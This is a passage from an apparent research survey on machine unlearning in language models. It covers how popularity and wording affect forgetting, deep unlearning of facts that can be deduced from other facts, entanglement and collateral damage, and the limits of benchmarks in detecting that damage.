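In the released model, popular facts lost about half as much accuracy as rare ones, as the OLMo results would suggest. After fine-tuning, popular facts lost more than twice as much as rare ones, and removing them harmed the retain set more. The reversal depends on how strong the unlearning is, since popular facts in the fine-tuned model still resisted unlearning at low learning rates.

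Borisiuk and colleagues also report that the released model improved on popular facts during unlearning, because its answers overlapped more with the reference wording (0.766 before, above 0.9 after). They interpret this as relearning, but the accuracy ratings fell in the same runs, so the answers more likely moved closer to the reference in form. Gemma 7B fits the pattern less well. At the same learning rate, its released version lost more on popular facts than on rare ones under all three methods, although Borisiuk and colleagues judge that rare facts were easier to erase over the whole range of learning rates.

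The popularity measure adds up the Wikipedia links of both entities in a fact, so "What is the country of Cayenne?" counts as popular because the answer is France. Popular facts about cities probably share many answers, so lowering the probability of "France" for one city could lower it for others.

Shah and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their contrary result. They scored each prompt by how many well-connected names it contained, using a graph of which people, places and things the source texts mention together. Before unlearning, the models recalled more when prompts scored higher, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. Eldan and Russinovich's method weakened the correlations to between 0.16 and 0.33. Gradient ascent made them negative, between −0.14 and −0.25, for both subjects and all four models. They think that well-connected facts share weights with many others in the forget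 set, so gradient ascent changes those weights repeatedly.

To test whether connections were the cause, they rewrote weakly connected prompts to name people or things the prompts had only implied. Recall rose from 0.11 to 0.69 under Eldan and Russinovich's method, perhaps only because the extra names were helpful clues. Under gradient ascent it fell from 0.13 to 0.04, which clues can't explain. But another result doesn't fit this account well. Prompts that claimed authority, such as being a Hogwarts records official, had the highest connection scores on average, yet under gradient ascent they drew out 5 to 17 percentage points more facts than plain prompts. The negative correlations are also small, and they describe prompts rather than how often a fact appeared in training.

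*ShadowBench* (2026) finds no consistent relationship between how popular a subject is and how easily a model forgets it. After NPO on Qwen3-8B, the model's accuracy on the facts it was meant to forget was 64.9% for a popular technology subject and 90% for an obscure one, but in sports it was 79% for the popular subject and 60% for the obscure one. These few representative cases are not enough to compare with the OLMo results, but they make it unsafe to assume that an obscure fact will be easy to remove.

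### How the training text words and groups facts

In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) found that training on paraphrases made facts easier to unlearn, although it should make them harder to unlearn if repeating a fact ten times in different words protects it. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B on 862 facts about 100 invented people, and also fine-tuned Llama 2 on TOFU's invented authors. One version of the training data stated each fact once, and another stated it in three different ways. They then unlearned some of the facts with gradient ascent or with task vectors, a method that trains a copy of the model heavily on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change from the original weights.

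The main measure is the area under a curve that shows how much of the retained knowledge survives as the unwanted knowledge falls. A score of 0.5 means both disappear at the same rate, and a score of 1 means only the unwanted knowledge disappears. Paraphrased training did as well or better in 44 of 48 comparisons on tests with new wordings, and in 39 of 48 on tests with the original training sentences. The 48 comparisons come from 24 experiments, each scored in two ways, and many of the wins are tiny. With new wordings, the average score over the 24 experiments rose only from about 0.605 to 0.635.

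The two findings are compatible because they compare different things. Krishnan and colleagues repeated only one group of facts, then asked which group was harder to remove from the same model. Wu and colleagues paraphrased everything, including the facts they wanted to keep. Paraphrasing may therefore have helped by strengthening the retained facts, without weakening the unwanted ones.

Grouping had a larger effect. When Wu and colleagues merged all the facts about each person into a single paragraph and tried to remove scattered facts, most scores were close to 0.5, so the models lost wanted and unwanted facts at about the same rate. Scores were higher (0.58 to 0.60) for the TOFU authors, where the forget set covered everything about two people and so never split a paragraph. To check that this was the reason, they chose 12 people from the first dataset to forget completely, and every score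 improved by 0.02 to 0.13. Keeping the scattered forget set but writing each paragraph as a string of one-fact sentences also raised the scores, by 0.09 to 0.14.

Ordinary prose rarely separates facts so neatly. *DUSK* (2026) tested nine recent methods on documents that mix facts unique to the forget set with shared facts that the model should keep. The methods often removed the surface text, but they either erased shared facts too or failed to remove some of the unique ones.

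Wu and colleagues suggest that developers identify likely targets before training and rewrite the text to isolate them. Developers who could identify the targets that early could also leave them out. Wu and colleagues answer that preferences are hard to anticipate, since one celebrity may want a model to forget family details that another is happy to have known. They only tested fine-tuning, so it is uncertain whether the benefit would carry over to pretraining. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that in two models that handle images and text, fine-tuned knowledge collapsed within the first pass of unlearning, while knowledge from pretraining faded much more slowly.

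## Facts that can be worked out from other facts

The OLMo experiments left open how much a fact's connections to other facts matter. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) built a test around an invented family, so they could decide exactly which facts imply which. They call a fact deeply unlearned if no one can deduce it from the facts the model still knows. If the model has lost the fact but keeps others that imply it, the unlearning is only superficial.

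In symbols, let K be the set of facts the model knew, D the facts that unlearning deleted, and R a set of rules such as "a person's mother has that person as a child". Write Ω(K \ D, R) for everything that follows from the remaining facts under the rules. Unlearning a fact k is deep if

k ∉ Ω(K \ D, R).

### A family of four

In Wu and colleagues' example, the target for removal is the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. A model that has lost it may still retain the facts that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier. Suppose the couple also has a daughter, Tessa, and there are no stepchildren or half-siblings. The target then follows in five ways from six other facts the model has learned: Wyatt's mother is Camila, Wyatt's father is Xavier, Wyatt's sister is Tessa, Camila's husband is Xavier, Camila's daughter is Tessa, and Tessa's father is Xavier.

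| Facts used | Why Wyatt must be Camila's child |
|---|---|
| Wyatt's mother is Camila | This is the same fact stated in reverse |
| Camila's husband is Xavier; Wyatt's father is Xavier | Her husband's son is her son |
| Camila's daughter is Tessa; Wyatt's sister is Tessa | Her daughter's brother is her son |
| Camila's husband is Xavier; Tessa's father is Xavier; Wyatt's sister is Tessa | Wyatt has the same father as his sister, and that father is Camila's husband |
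| Camila's daughter is Tessa; Tessa's father is Xavier; Wyatt's father is Xavier | Wyatt and Tessa share a father, so they are siblings, and Tessa is Camila's |

The fact about Wyatt's mother must be deleted because it gives the answer by itself. Deleting two more facts can block the other four derivations. Deleting the facts about Wyatt's father and sister works because nothing then connects Wyatt to the family, and deleting those about Camila's husband and daughter disconnects Camila in the same way. Deleting the facts about Camila's husband and Wyatt's sister fails because the last derivation in the table still works. The smallest successful deletion is therefore the target plus three of the six supporting facts.

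The number of routes between Camila and Wyatt that have no fact in common is also three: the direct one, one through Xavier and one through Tessa. Breaking each route takes a separate deletion. If facts are links in a network, then by Karl Menger's theorem in graph theory, the smallest number of links whose removal separates two points equals the largest number of routes between them that share no link. Without Tessa, deleting two supporting facts would have been enough.

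### The first test of deep unlearning

Wu and colleagues invented 100 people in four generations, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts (birth years, birthplaces and jobs) and 48 rules for deducing one relationship from another. They fine-tuned four models on these facts and then tried to unlearn 55 of the family relationships, one at a time.

Scoring the result is complicated, because there are usually several ways to block every derivation. Wu and colleagues call a set of deletions minimal if it blocks them all and would fail if it left out any one of its facts. The Ross family has four minimal sets, two with four facts and two with five, counting the target. For more than half of the facts in the dataset, a randomized search found between 6 and 17. Recall measures how much of a minimal set M the method deleted, using whichever set gives the best result:

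recall = max over M of |D ∩ M| / |M|

Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set which the model keeps. For example, a method that deleted the target and the facts about Wyatt's mother and father would have a recall of 3/4 and an accuracy of 1. But anyone could still deduce the target through Tessa, because any recall below 1 leaves at least one derivation intact.

The table shows results for the two larger models.

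| Method | Recall at accuracy ≥ 0.8, Llama 2 7B | Recall at accuracy ≥ 0.8, Llama 3 8B | Accuracy at recall ≥ 0.8, Llama 2 7B | Accuracy at recall ≥ 0.8, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| NPO | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Task vectors | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

No method reached 0.8 on both measures. In the best case, gradient ascent on Llama 2, the model lost 23% of the other facts by the time recall reached 0.8. That is about 160 facts lost to hide one, which a recall of 0.8 doesn't fully do. Most of the damage was to other family relationships. The model kept about 60% of these, compared with more than 80% of the biographical facts. A variant of Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter method did far worse than the other three. Superficial unlearning was easier, and gradient ascent achieved it with no significant loss of accuracy.

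These numbers are partly a result of the setup. The forget set contained only the target, so the methods had no information about which other facts to remove, and recall could rise only when the damage happened to spread to the right facts. Wu and colleagues also did not use a retain loss, which might have protected the rest of the family. Two of the ten printed rules for "child" would also make a son-in-law or daughter-in-law a child. This is presumably a misprint, because the rule behind the paper's Camila example is missing from the list.

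Real facts can seldom be deduced from one another by strict rules, so Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, judged how strongly the remaining facts suggest the deleted one. They used a database built largely on Wikipedia to pick 200 facts that each of two models had learned, then made the models unlearn them. They collected related facts, up to three steps away, that the unlearned model still affirmed, and had OpenAI's o4-mini rate from 0 to 5 how well these supported the deleted fact. In most settings, the forgetting score was at least 20% lower than when they tested the deleted fact alone. Some of the largest percentage drops were in scores already close to zero, such as one that fell from 0.037 to −0.003.

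In one case, a model was no longer confident that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto, but it still affirmed that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. These two statements make the deleted fact a good guess but don't prove it, since an architect can work for a company without designing all its buildings. A test like this counts educated guesses as leaks. Counting them is reasonable for private information, where a good guess can do harm, but it makes the list of facts to delete much longer.

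### Finding the routes and cutting them

If unlearning fails because the forget set omits the supporting facts, the obvious remedy is to add them. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method that finds these facts in the model itself and deletes as few of them as it can. The method, DUMIC ("deep unlearning via minimum inferential cuts"), works with any of the usual unlearning losses. Most of the team had also worked on the 2025 test.

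The method begins with a search for a chain of relations from the target's subject, say Camila, to Wyatt. The researchers prompt the model for facts about Camila and list every name in the reply. They then use a tool called the Jacobian lens to read the model's middle layers, and add any names that are represented there but missing from the reply. For each name, they query the model again to check whether a definite relation connects it to Camila. If one does, they repeat the process from that name, until a chain reaches Wyatt or the length limit.

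Many of these chains do not support the target fact. For example, two characters may both know Dumbledore without being related. Wang and colleagues therefore use another language model to check whether the facts in each chain together support the target, and discard the chains that fail. They also use multiple-choice questions to drop facts that the original model answers incorrectly or with low confidence.

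The last step chooses what to delete. Each remaining fact t has a weight u(t), which is the original model's confidence in it, adjusted to match how often the model is right. Among all the sets C that break every chain, they choose the one with the smallest total:

C* = argmin over C of Σ u(t), summed over the facts t in C.

They then unlearn C* together with the target. In the Ross family, suppose the model's confidence is 0.8 for Wyatt's mother, 0.7 for his father and 0.6 for his sister, and 0.95 for Camila's husband and 0.9 for her daughter. The total for cutting Wyatt off is 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2.1, and the total for cutting Camila off is 0.8 + 0.95 + 0.9 = 2.65. Wyatt's total is lower, so the method would delete the facts about his relatives.

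Confidence is only a rough measure of how important a deleted fact is, because a model can assign high confidence to a trivial fact and low confidence to an important one. Weighting by confidence tends to protect well-established knowledge, which is sensible when the target is obscure. When the target is well known, most of the facts that support it are probably well known too, so the method can delete little without losing important knowledge.

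### How well the cut worked

For the evaluation, Wang and colleagues used two strong language models to extract 1,862 characters, places and other entities from the seven Harry Potter novels, along with 4,122 relations between them. For each test model, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, they kept only the facts it could demonstrably recall, so the two models have different targets and supporting facts. From each model's list, they chose the 100 facts with the most verified chains leading to them.

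The experiment compared three forget sets. For Qwen, the first held only the 100 targets, the second added the cut, for a total of 236 facts, and the third added every supporting fact the search had found, for a total of 616. The counts for Gemma were similar.

The forgetting score measures damage to the chains. A chain scores 1 if the unlearned model gets any fact in it wrong. Otherwise, its score is the relative fall in the model's confidence in the chain's fact that it is least sure of. Wang and colleagues averaged the scores over the chains for each target, and then over targets. To measure side effects, they checked whether the model gave the same answers as before on 30 other facts near each target. Each cell below gives the forgetting score, followed by the share of nearby answers that stayed the same.

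| Model and method | Targets only | Targets and cut | Targets and all supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.799 / 0.885 | 0.926 / 0.745 | 0.963 / 0.707 |
| Qwen, SimNPO | 0.806 / 0.854 | 0.905 / 0.780 | 0.946 / 0.652 |
| Qwen, NPO with retain loss | 0.555 / 0.948 | 0.883 / 0.891 | 0.947 / 0.613 |
| Gemma, gradient ascent | 0.552 / 0.888 | 0.690 / 0.905 | 1.000 / 0.000 |
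| Gemma, SimNPO | 0.419 / 0.898 | 0.687 / 0.905 | 0.809 / 0.790 |
| Gemma, NPO with retain loss | 0.387 / 0.926 | 0.583 / 0.844 | 0.999 / 0.196 |

The cut improved forgetting in all ten combinations of model and method tested, and usually preserved far more nearby knowledge than deleting every supporting fact did. The best trade-off was on Qwen with NPO and a retain loss, where forgetting rose from 0.555 to 0.883 and nearby consistency fell by only about six points. Gemma's perfect score under gradient ascent is meaningless because the model had collapsed. Its score on a test of written reasoning fell from 0.814 to zero, although its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell only from 0.760 to 0.738. OLMo's multiple-choice scores were also insensitive to damage.

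Part of the gain comes from training on more examples. When Wang and colleagues enlarged Qwen's target-only forget set to 236 examples, gradient ascent scored 0.871, more than half of the way from 0.799 to 0.926. Across the five methods, the extra examples account for a third to three quarters of the improvement. The choice of facts still matters, but less than it appears to in the main results. With every method, the cut also damaged nearby knowledge more than the target-only set of equal size did.

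Averaging can also make unlearning look more complete than it is. If a target has twenty chains and the model loses nineteen, the target scores at least 0.95, even though the remaining chain may be enough to recover it. The search also misses some chains. On Gemma it found 1,376 valid chains, and would have found only 828 without the Jacobian lens, while the graph built from the books contained 2,794. It found none for 7 of the 100 targets. Wang and colleagues did not try to get the unlearned models to reconstruct the targets, so the scores measure how much support remains but not whether anyone could use it.

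Forgetting also became less effective as the number of targets grew. Averaged over the five methods on Qwen, the score was 0.99 for 50 targets, 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. SimNPO's score fell the most, from 0.996 to 0.485. The researchers suspect that the search covered less of the support for the additional targets. Results were worse still with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. With LoRA, unlearning the targets alone gave negative scores for three of the five methods, meaning the model became more confident in the supporting facts overall. The cut raised all five scores, but one stayed slightly below zero.

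### Why foundational facts cost more to delete

As a rough guide, Menger's theorem implies that deleting a fact takes at least one more deletion for every independent route to it. The fact that Montreal is in Canada can be worked out by many routes. One goes through Quebec, and another through the 1976 Olympics, since Montreal was the host city and Canada the host country. Breaking these two routes means deleting some basic geography and some Olympic history. Each deletion leaves the other routes intact, including the many through sports teams, universities and politicians.

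The supporting facts can themselves be deduced from other facts. To block a derivation, Wu and colleagues choose one of the facts it relies on to remove, then have to stop the model from deducing that fact too, and so on. This is why removing a single family relationship could require more than ten deletions in a world of only 100 people.

A fact that supports many conclusions is harder to delete because those conclusions are also evidence for it. Wei and colleagues mention that Paris hosts the Élysée Palace, and that the palace is the seat of the French government. Both are true because Paris is the capital, so anyone can infer the capital from them if only that fact is deleted. Deleting these consequences too removes much of what the model knows about France.

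Testing a fact's consequences can also reveal that unlearning has only suppressed it. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked unlearned models questions that require a forgotten fact as an unstated step, such as which continent Louis Joseph was a citizen of, when the forgotten fact is that he was French. After NPO, Llama 3.1 8B lost 72% of its accuracy on direct questions and 61% on chains like this one, but only 31% on questions that it could answer by elimination and 27% on questions that reason backward from a denied consequence. The pattern depended on the method, since after RMU the same model lost 22% on direct questions and 81% on elimination. Some of the surviving answers may be guesses, because there are few continents to choose from, but a developer who tests only direct questions could badly overestimate or underestimate how much the model has forgotten.

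A map of which facts imply which would miss some connections, because facts can also be linked through the network's internal structure. In November 2026, Li, Zhu and colleagues showed in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* that deleting some people, places or things can damage what a model knows about others that nobody asked to delete, if the model represents them in similar ways. The requested items act as proxies for the damaged one, even if they have no obvious connection with it. On a scale from 0 to 1, knowledge of the unrequested items fell by 0.33 on average, compared with 0.05 after equally large requests chosen at random. A provider that checked only the requested items would report success. Long lists of deletions could be riskier, since the model may represent each item on the list in a similar way to others that are not on it.

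Whether deep unlearning is desirable depends on why the information is being removed. *Breaking Chains* (2024), an early study of linked facts, notes that researchers may disagree about how many steps of a chain to unlearn, because facts are so interconnected that the deletions could spread widely. Deep unlearning is also a stricter standard than retrain equivalence, since a model retrained on everything except the sentence about Camila and Wyatt would fail the test. That model is the right result for someone who wants their own records out of the training data. The stricter standard makes sense when the information itself is dangerous, or when a person would be harmed if others worked it out.

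### Harmless facts in harmful combinations

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, make a similar argument about dangerous abilities. They distinguish knowledge, which is often a specific fact or pattern, from a capability, which arises when a model combines many pieces of knowledge, possibly from different fields. Each piece can be harmless and useful. For example, a model that has unlearned a particular software exploit might rebuild it from basic programming concepts, and deleting those concepts would ruin the model as a programming assistant. Barez and colleagues conclude that unlearning is better suited to removing data than to controlling capabilities, and that it can only be one part of a wider set of safety measures.

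The family tree illustrates the difficulty, but removing a dangerous capability differs from removing a family fact. Wang and colleagues could compute which facts to remove because they had a definite target and could list most of the routes to it. An ability to cause harm can't be reduced to a single target sentence, and no one can list every way of acquiring it. But the derivations in the Ross family also take only two or three steps and need no judgment, whereas building something dangerous from textbook knowledge could take many steps, including some that no textbook spells out. Barez and colleagues offer no experiment showing that a model has rebuilt a dangerous capability after unlearning, so their argument depends on how plausible the recombination is.

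A model may not work out a fact even when it knows the facts that imply it. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models recalled the individual facts perfectly. But when they had to name the birthplace of Russ's spouse without writing out any reasoning, they did no better than chance, even though their training had included hundreds of worked examples about other couples. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar weakness in 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens, far less text than is used to train commercial models. None reliably beat guessing on a two-step question about birth years, even when a seven-sentence prompt contained all the necessary facts.

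This reply is weaker than it seems. The models in Balesni and colleagues' experiment did well once they could reason in writing, which any user can ask for. They could also combine two facts without written reasoning if both had appeared in the same document, or if one came from pretraining, as the supporting facts for real knowledge usually do. Larger models are better at this. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* found that, without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4. The user can make the derivation instead of the model. Someone who wants to know whether Wyatt is Camila's son can ask who her husband is and who Wyatt's father is, then draw the conclusion. The reply is stronger for dangerous capabilities, because a user who lacks expertise may not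 know which harmless questions to ask. But the protection then depends on the model also being unable to plan the derivation, so it weakens as models get better at reasoning.

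## Biology in models trained on Wikipedia

When a developer removes biology from a language model, the model tends to get worse at medicine and chemistry too. The usual explanation is entanglement, but this is hard to test. If biology is harder to remove than military history, the cause could be any of the many other differences between the two subjects. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (September 2026), Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt used the same methods to remove biology from six models that had trained on the same articles but differed in how far biology was entangled with everything else.

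### Earlier evidence from image classifiers

Two years before, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, had proposed a way to put a number on entanglement. An image classifier turns each picture into a list of numbers before it decides what the picture shows, so a set of pictures forms a cloud of points. Let μ_R and μ_F be the centers of the retain and forget clouds, μ the center of all the data, and V_R and V_F the average squared distance of the points in each cloud from its own center. The entanglement score is

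ES = (V_R + V_F) / (½ · (‖μ_R − μ‖² + ‖μ_F − μ‖²)).

The score is high when the clouds are wide and their centers are close together. Suppose two clouds of equal size each have a variance of 1. If their centers are 10 apart, each lies 5 from the overall center and the score is 2/25 = 0.08. If the centers are 2 apart, the score is 2.

Zhao and colleagues sorted the training pictures by their distance from the overall center and took forget sets of 3,000 pictures from different parts of the list. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the three sets scored about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. As the score rose, the accuracy of every unlearning method moved further from that of a retrained model. Methods that teach the classifier random wrong labels did especially badly. If two pictures have nearly the same internal representation, a classifier that learns to label one a frog will probably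 label the other a frog too.

These comparisons used the same classifier with different pictures, so other differences between the pictures could have contributed. Zhao and colleagues found that memorization also matters, because most methods worked less well on pictures that the classifier had memorized. Separating entanglement from such differences requires changing the model while keeping the data the same.

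### How to train a model with less entanglement

Wybitul and colleagues used selective gradient masking (SGTM) to separate biology from other subjects. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) had designed SGTM, in *Beyond Data Filtering*, to concentrate a subject in a small part of a network so that developers could delete that part, but Wybitul and colleagues did not delete anything.

The models have 254 million parameters in 16 layers and were trained on English Wikipedia, about 3.7 billion tokens. Wikipedia's own classifier sorted the articles by topic. The biology articles, which contain 3.7% of the tokens, were the forget set. Articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment were treated as adjacent to biology, and all the others, from geography to physics, made up the retain set.

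Each layer has 32 attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and 4,096 hidden units, which process the information at each word. SGTM reserves one head and 64 units in every layer as a "biology subnetwork".

| Text | Biology subnetwork during prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Biology articles | On | Biology subnetwork only |
| A random 10% of other text | Off | All the other weights |
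| The remaining 90% of other text | On | All weights |

For a biology article, the whole network predicts the next word, but training sets the gradients to zero for every weight outside the subnetwork, so only the subnetwork learns from the article. For the 10%, training sets the subnetwork's weights to zero during prediction, so the other weights learn to predict without it.

Shilov and colleagues found that less leaks through the other 90% than one might expect, even though an article about hospitals contains plenty of biology and can change any weight. They trained a model on English and Spanish stories, with a subnetwork reserved for Spanish, then examined the gradients with all masking turned off. The gradients from Spanish text still fell mainly on the weights reserved for Spanish. Once those weights hold some Spanish, further Spanish text tends to use them and therefore change them,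 an effect known as absorption.

Wybitul and colleagues varied how entangled biology was with other knowledge by using SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training steps, with ordinary training before that. Spreading the SGTM steps throughout training would not have produced such a gradual range, because absorption would have separated biology strongly even at a low percentage.

To check the result, the researchers averaged the last layer's activations over each test passage, scaled the averages to equal length, and compared their distributions across subjects. They used the entanglement score and two standard measures of distance between distributions (maximum mean discrepancy and the sliced Wasserstein distance). By all three measures, biology moved away from the other subjects as the share of SGTM rose. Most of the change came between 40% and 60%, so the six models form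 two groups more than a steady progression. Retained and adjacent subjects, which SGTM treats alike, also drifted apart, but only a quarter to a third as much as biology and the retained subjects did. The researchers suspect that SGTM affected the adjacent articles more than the retained ones because the adjacent articles contain unlabeled biology.

### The price of forgetting biology

Three unlearning methods then went to work on each model, without any information about how it had been trained. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) adds a weight to ordinary gradient ascent, so that its forget loss becomes

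ℓ_forget = p^α · log p,

where p is the probability of the actual next token. The weight p^α directs more of the effort to tokens the model predicts confidently. With α at 0.1, the setting here, this is a mild correction: a token with a probability of 1% still counts 63% as much as a certain one. Weight-divergence regularization (WDR) never uses the biology text. It minimizes

L = E_R(−log p) − λ · √(average of (θ − θ₀)²),

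where θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ for the current ones. The model moves as far as it can from where it began while still predicting the retained text well, and knowledge that the retained text does not protect decays. The last method was RMU, which scrambles the activations on biology text.

An unlearning method can avoid damaging other knowledge simply by forgetting little, so the researchers compared the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. If loss is measured in nats, as is usual, this means the probability given to the correct next token had fallen by about a third on average. They measured the damage as the rise in loss on the other subjects. The table shows how much larger this rise was in the fully entangled model, trained without SGTM, than in the most disentangled ones.

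| Method | Cost to retained subjects | Cost to adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times | About 4 times |
| WDR | About 1.3 times | Higher, but the error ranges overlap |
| RMU | About 4 times | No clear order |

WGA gives the clearest result. The fully entangled model lost the most performance at every level of forgetting, and the models split into the same two groups as in the measurements of entanglement. Under WDR, the error ranges overlap for the retained subjects too. RMU's ratio is large, but the losses behind it are very small, about a hundredth the size of WDR's, and the model with 20% SGTM was an exception to the pattern, doing about as well as the disentangled group.

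Adjacent subjects were the harder test because they are closest to biology and none of the methods trained on them, so nothing protected them directly. Wybitul and colleagues think RMU damaged these subjects too little for them to detect an order. That is plausible, but it means that RMU, the method most associated with hazardous biology, has no result on the subjects that matter most.

They also caution that changing the training procedure may have altered more than entanglement. For example, the models had different losses before unlearning, so a rise of 0.4 may not mean that each lost the same share of what it had learned about biology. SGTM also concentrates biology in a few weights, which could explain the benefit. The five repetitions of each experiment repeated only the unlearning, using one trained model at each level, so the error ranges don't measure how much the results would vary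 if the models were trained again.

Even so, this is better evidence than a comparison of forget sets, because the data and algorithms were identical and the retained subjects fared better in the disentangled models under all three methods. It supports the view that entanglement is a cause of collateral damage, although the size of the effect in a large commercial model is unknown. A model that has already been trained is like the 0% model, in that its developer can't go back and separate biology from medicine. The developer can still try to find out which knowledge is at risk.

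### How far the damage spreads

For a very simple model, there is a formula. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, studied linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of an example's features. They deleted one example, with features x_f, by gradient ascent and compared the result with a retrained model. For large datasets, the extra squared error on a retained example with features x_q is approximately

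c · ⟨x_q, x_f⟩²,

where c is the same for every retained example and ⟨x_q, x_f⟩ measures how far the two point in the same direction. If all the feature lists have length one, an example with a similarity of 0.8 to the deleted one suffers 16 times as much extra error as an example with a similarity of 0.2. Neural networks are not linear, but a network that recognizes handwritten digits behaved in the way the formula suggests. After Dolgova and Stich deleted the nines, accuracy fell most for the digits that the network represented most like nines.

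They also analyze the common remedy of training on retained data during unlearning. When a simple classifier learns random labels for the forget set and correct labels for all the retained data, its predictions on the retained training examples can, in the limit, match a retrained model's perfectly. It can still be wrong on new examples that resemble the forget set, and checking the retain set would not reveal this damage.

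PreUnlearn, the June 2026 study by Su and colleagues, measured the spread in full-size language models. They divided Wikipedia passages into ten subjects by similarity and drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They unlearned each set separately from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B using gradient ascent, NPO, and UNDIAL, which trains a model on an adjusted version of its own predictions. They then tested each unlearned model on its forget set, other passages about the same subject, and the nine other subjects.

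They mainly measure the ratio of perplexity after unlearning to perplexity before. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a ratio of 1.5 corresponds to the loss increase of 0.4 in the biology experiment. For Llama with gradient ascent, they also wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages.

| Passages | Perplexity ratio | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
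| Same subject | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other subjects | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

In all six combinations of model and method, the average damage was greatest on the forget set, smaller on the same subject and smallest on other subjects, though it never disappeared. Accuracy showed a less clear pattern. Llama lost 9.3 points on the forget set, so it could still answer most of the questions it had answered before. It lost 3.6 points on the same subject and almost as much on unrelated subjects. Gradient ascent, which had no retain loss to limit the damage, raised perplexity everywhere, and much of that rise may reflect a general loss of fluency. NPO and UNDIAL did far less harm, but they also raised perplexity on the forget set by only 5% to 65%.

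*GONE*, whose tests of commonsense facts came up earlier, reports a similar result for single facts. It compares the quarter of retained facts most similar to the forgotten ones, in the model's own representations, with the quarter least similar. After unlearning, answer probability differed by 10% between the two groups.

### Predicting the damage beforehand

With the same method and settings, the damage in PreUnlearn varied by a factor of about two from one forget set to another. Su and colleagues therefore asked whether a developer could spot the risky sets without running the unlearning. They defined the damage to an evaluation set as

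ρ = log(its perplexity ratio) / log(the forget set's perplexity ratio).

A value of 0 means that unlearning did not affect performance on the evaluation set, and 1 means that it harmed performance there as much as on the target. The perplexity ratios in the table would give about 0.78 for the same subject and 0.52 for the others.

Three standard statistical models were trained to predict ρ from 80 features of the two sets of text, such as their length, vocabulary and similarity. The strongest single predictor was the distance between the centers of the two sets, with less damage when they were further apart. Forget sets of long, similar passages led to more damage. A separate program turns the passages into points, so computing these features doesn't require access to the language model's weights.

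The best of the three predictors explained between 58% and 89% of the variation in damage on a subject not used to train them, depending on the language model and unlearning method. But a developer would not know in advance which predictor was best. For Qwen with gradient ascent, the simplest predictor explained 75% on the new subject and the other two explained 50% and 26%, although both had beaten it in cross-validation on the other nine subjects. The rank correlations are also inconsistent. Su and colleagues report at least 0.86 for UNDIAL on both models in one analysis, but 0.59 for Llama in a control experiment that they say followed the same protocol. In that control, distance alone did as well as all 80 features for UNDIAL (0.60 against 0.59) but noticeably worse for NPO (0.35 against 0.56).

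This kind of screening could still save a developer from trying the worst forget sets and show where to add protection. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) also finds that performance degrades most on retained examples near the forget set, and proposes showing the model those examples more often during unlearning.

### Why average scores miss it

If unlearning does less damage to knowledge further from the target, a broad benchmark can miss the damage because it mostly tests distant knowledge. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so a model could lose much of its knowledge of virology without a visible change in its average score. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for such gaps in a published 7-billion-parameter model from which RMU had removed hazardous biology. They took keywords from the forget set, had a language model write harmless questions around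 them, and discarded any question that the forget set could help answer. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10.

| Test | Before RMU | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.585 | 0.574 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.813 | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench (open questions, out of 10) | 7.26 | 6.96 |
| Adjacent questions (out of 10) | 7.85 | 4.50 |

The unlearned model got the lowest possible grade on 45.7% of the adjacent questions, usually for an incomplete or meaningless answer, while the original model never got that grade. Using written answers instead of multiple choice explains only part of the contrast, because MT-Bench also requires written answers and the score on it hardly changed. Filtering left only 105 adjacent questions out of 1,000, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

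Ko and colleagues also trained a language model to find questions that the unlearned model would fail, and the answers to 98.7% of the resulting questions got the lowest grade. That figure is weak evidence of how common the failures are, because the search kept only questions that had already produced the worst answers. The individual cases are more informative. For example, the unlearned model could not coherently explain how virology relates to molecular biology, medicine and biochemistry.

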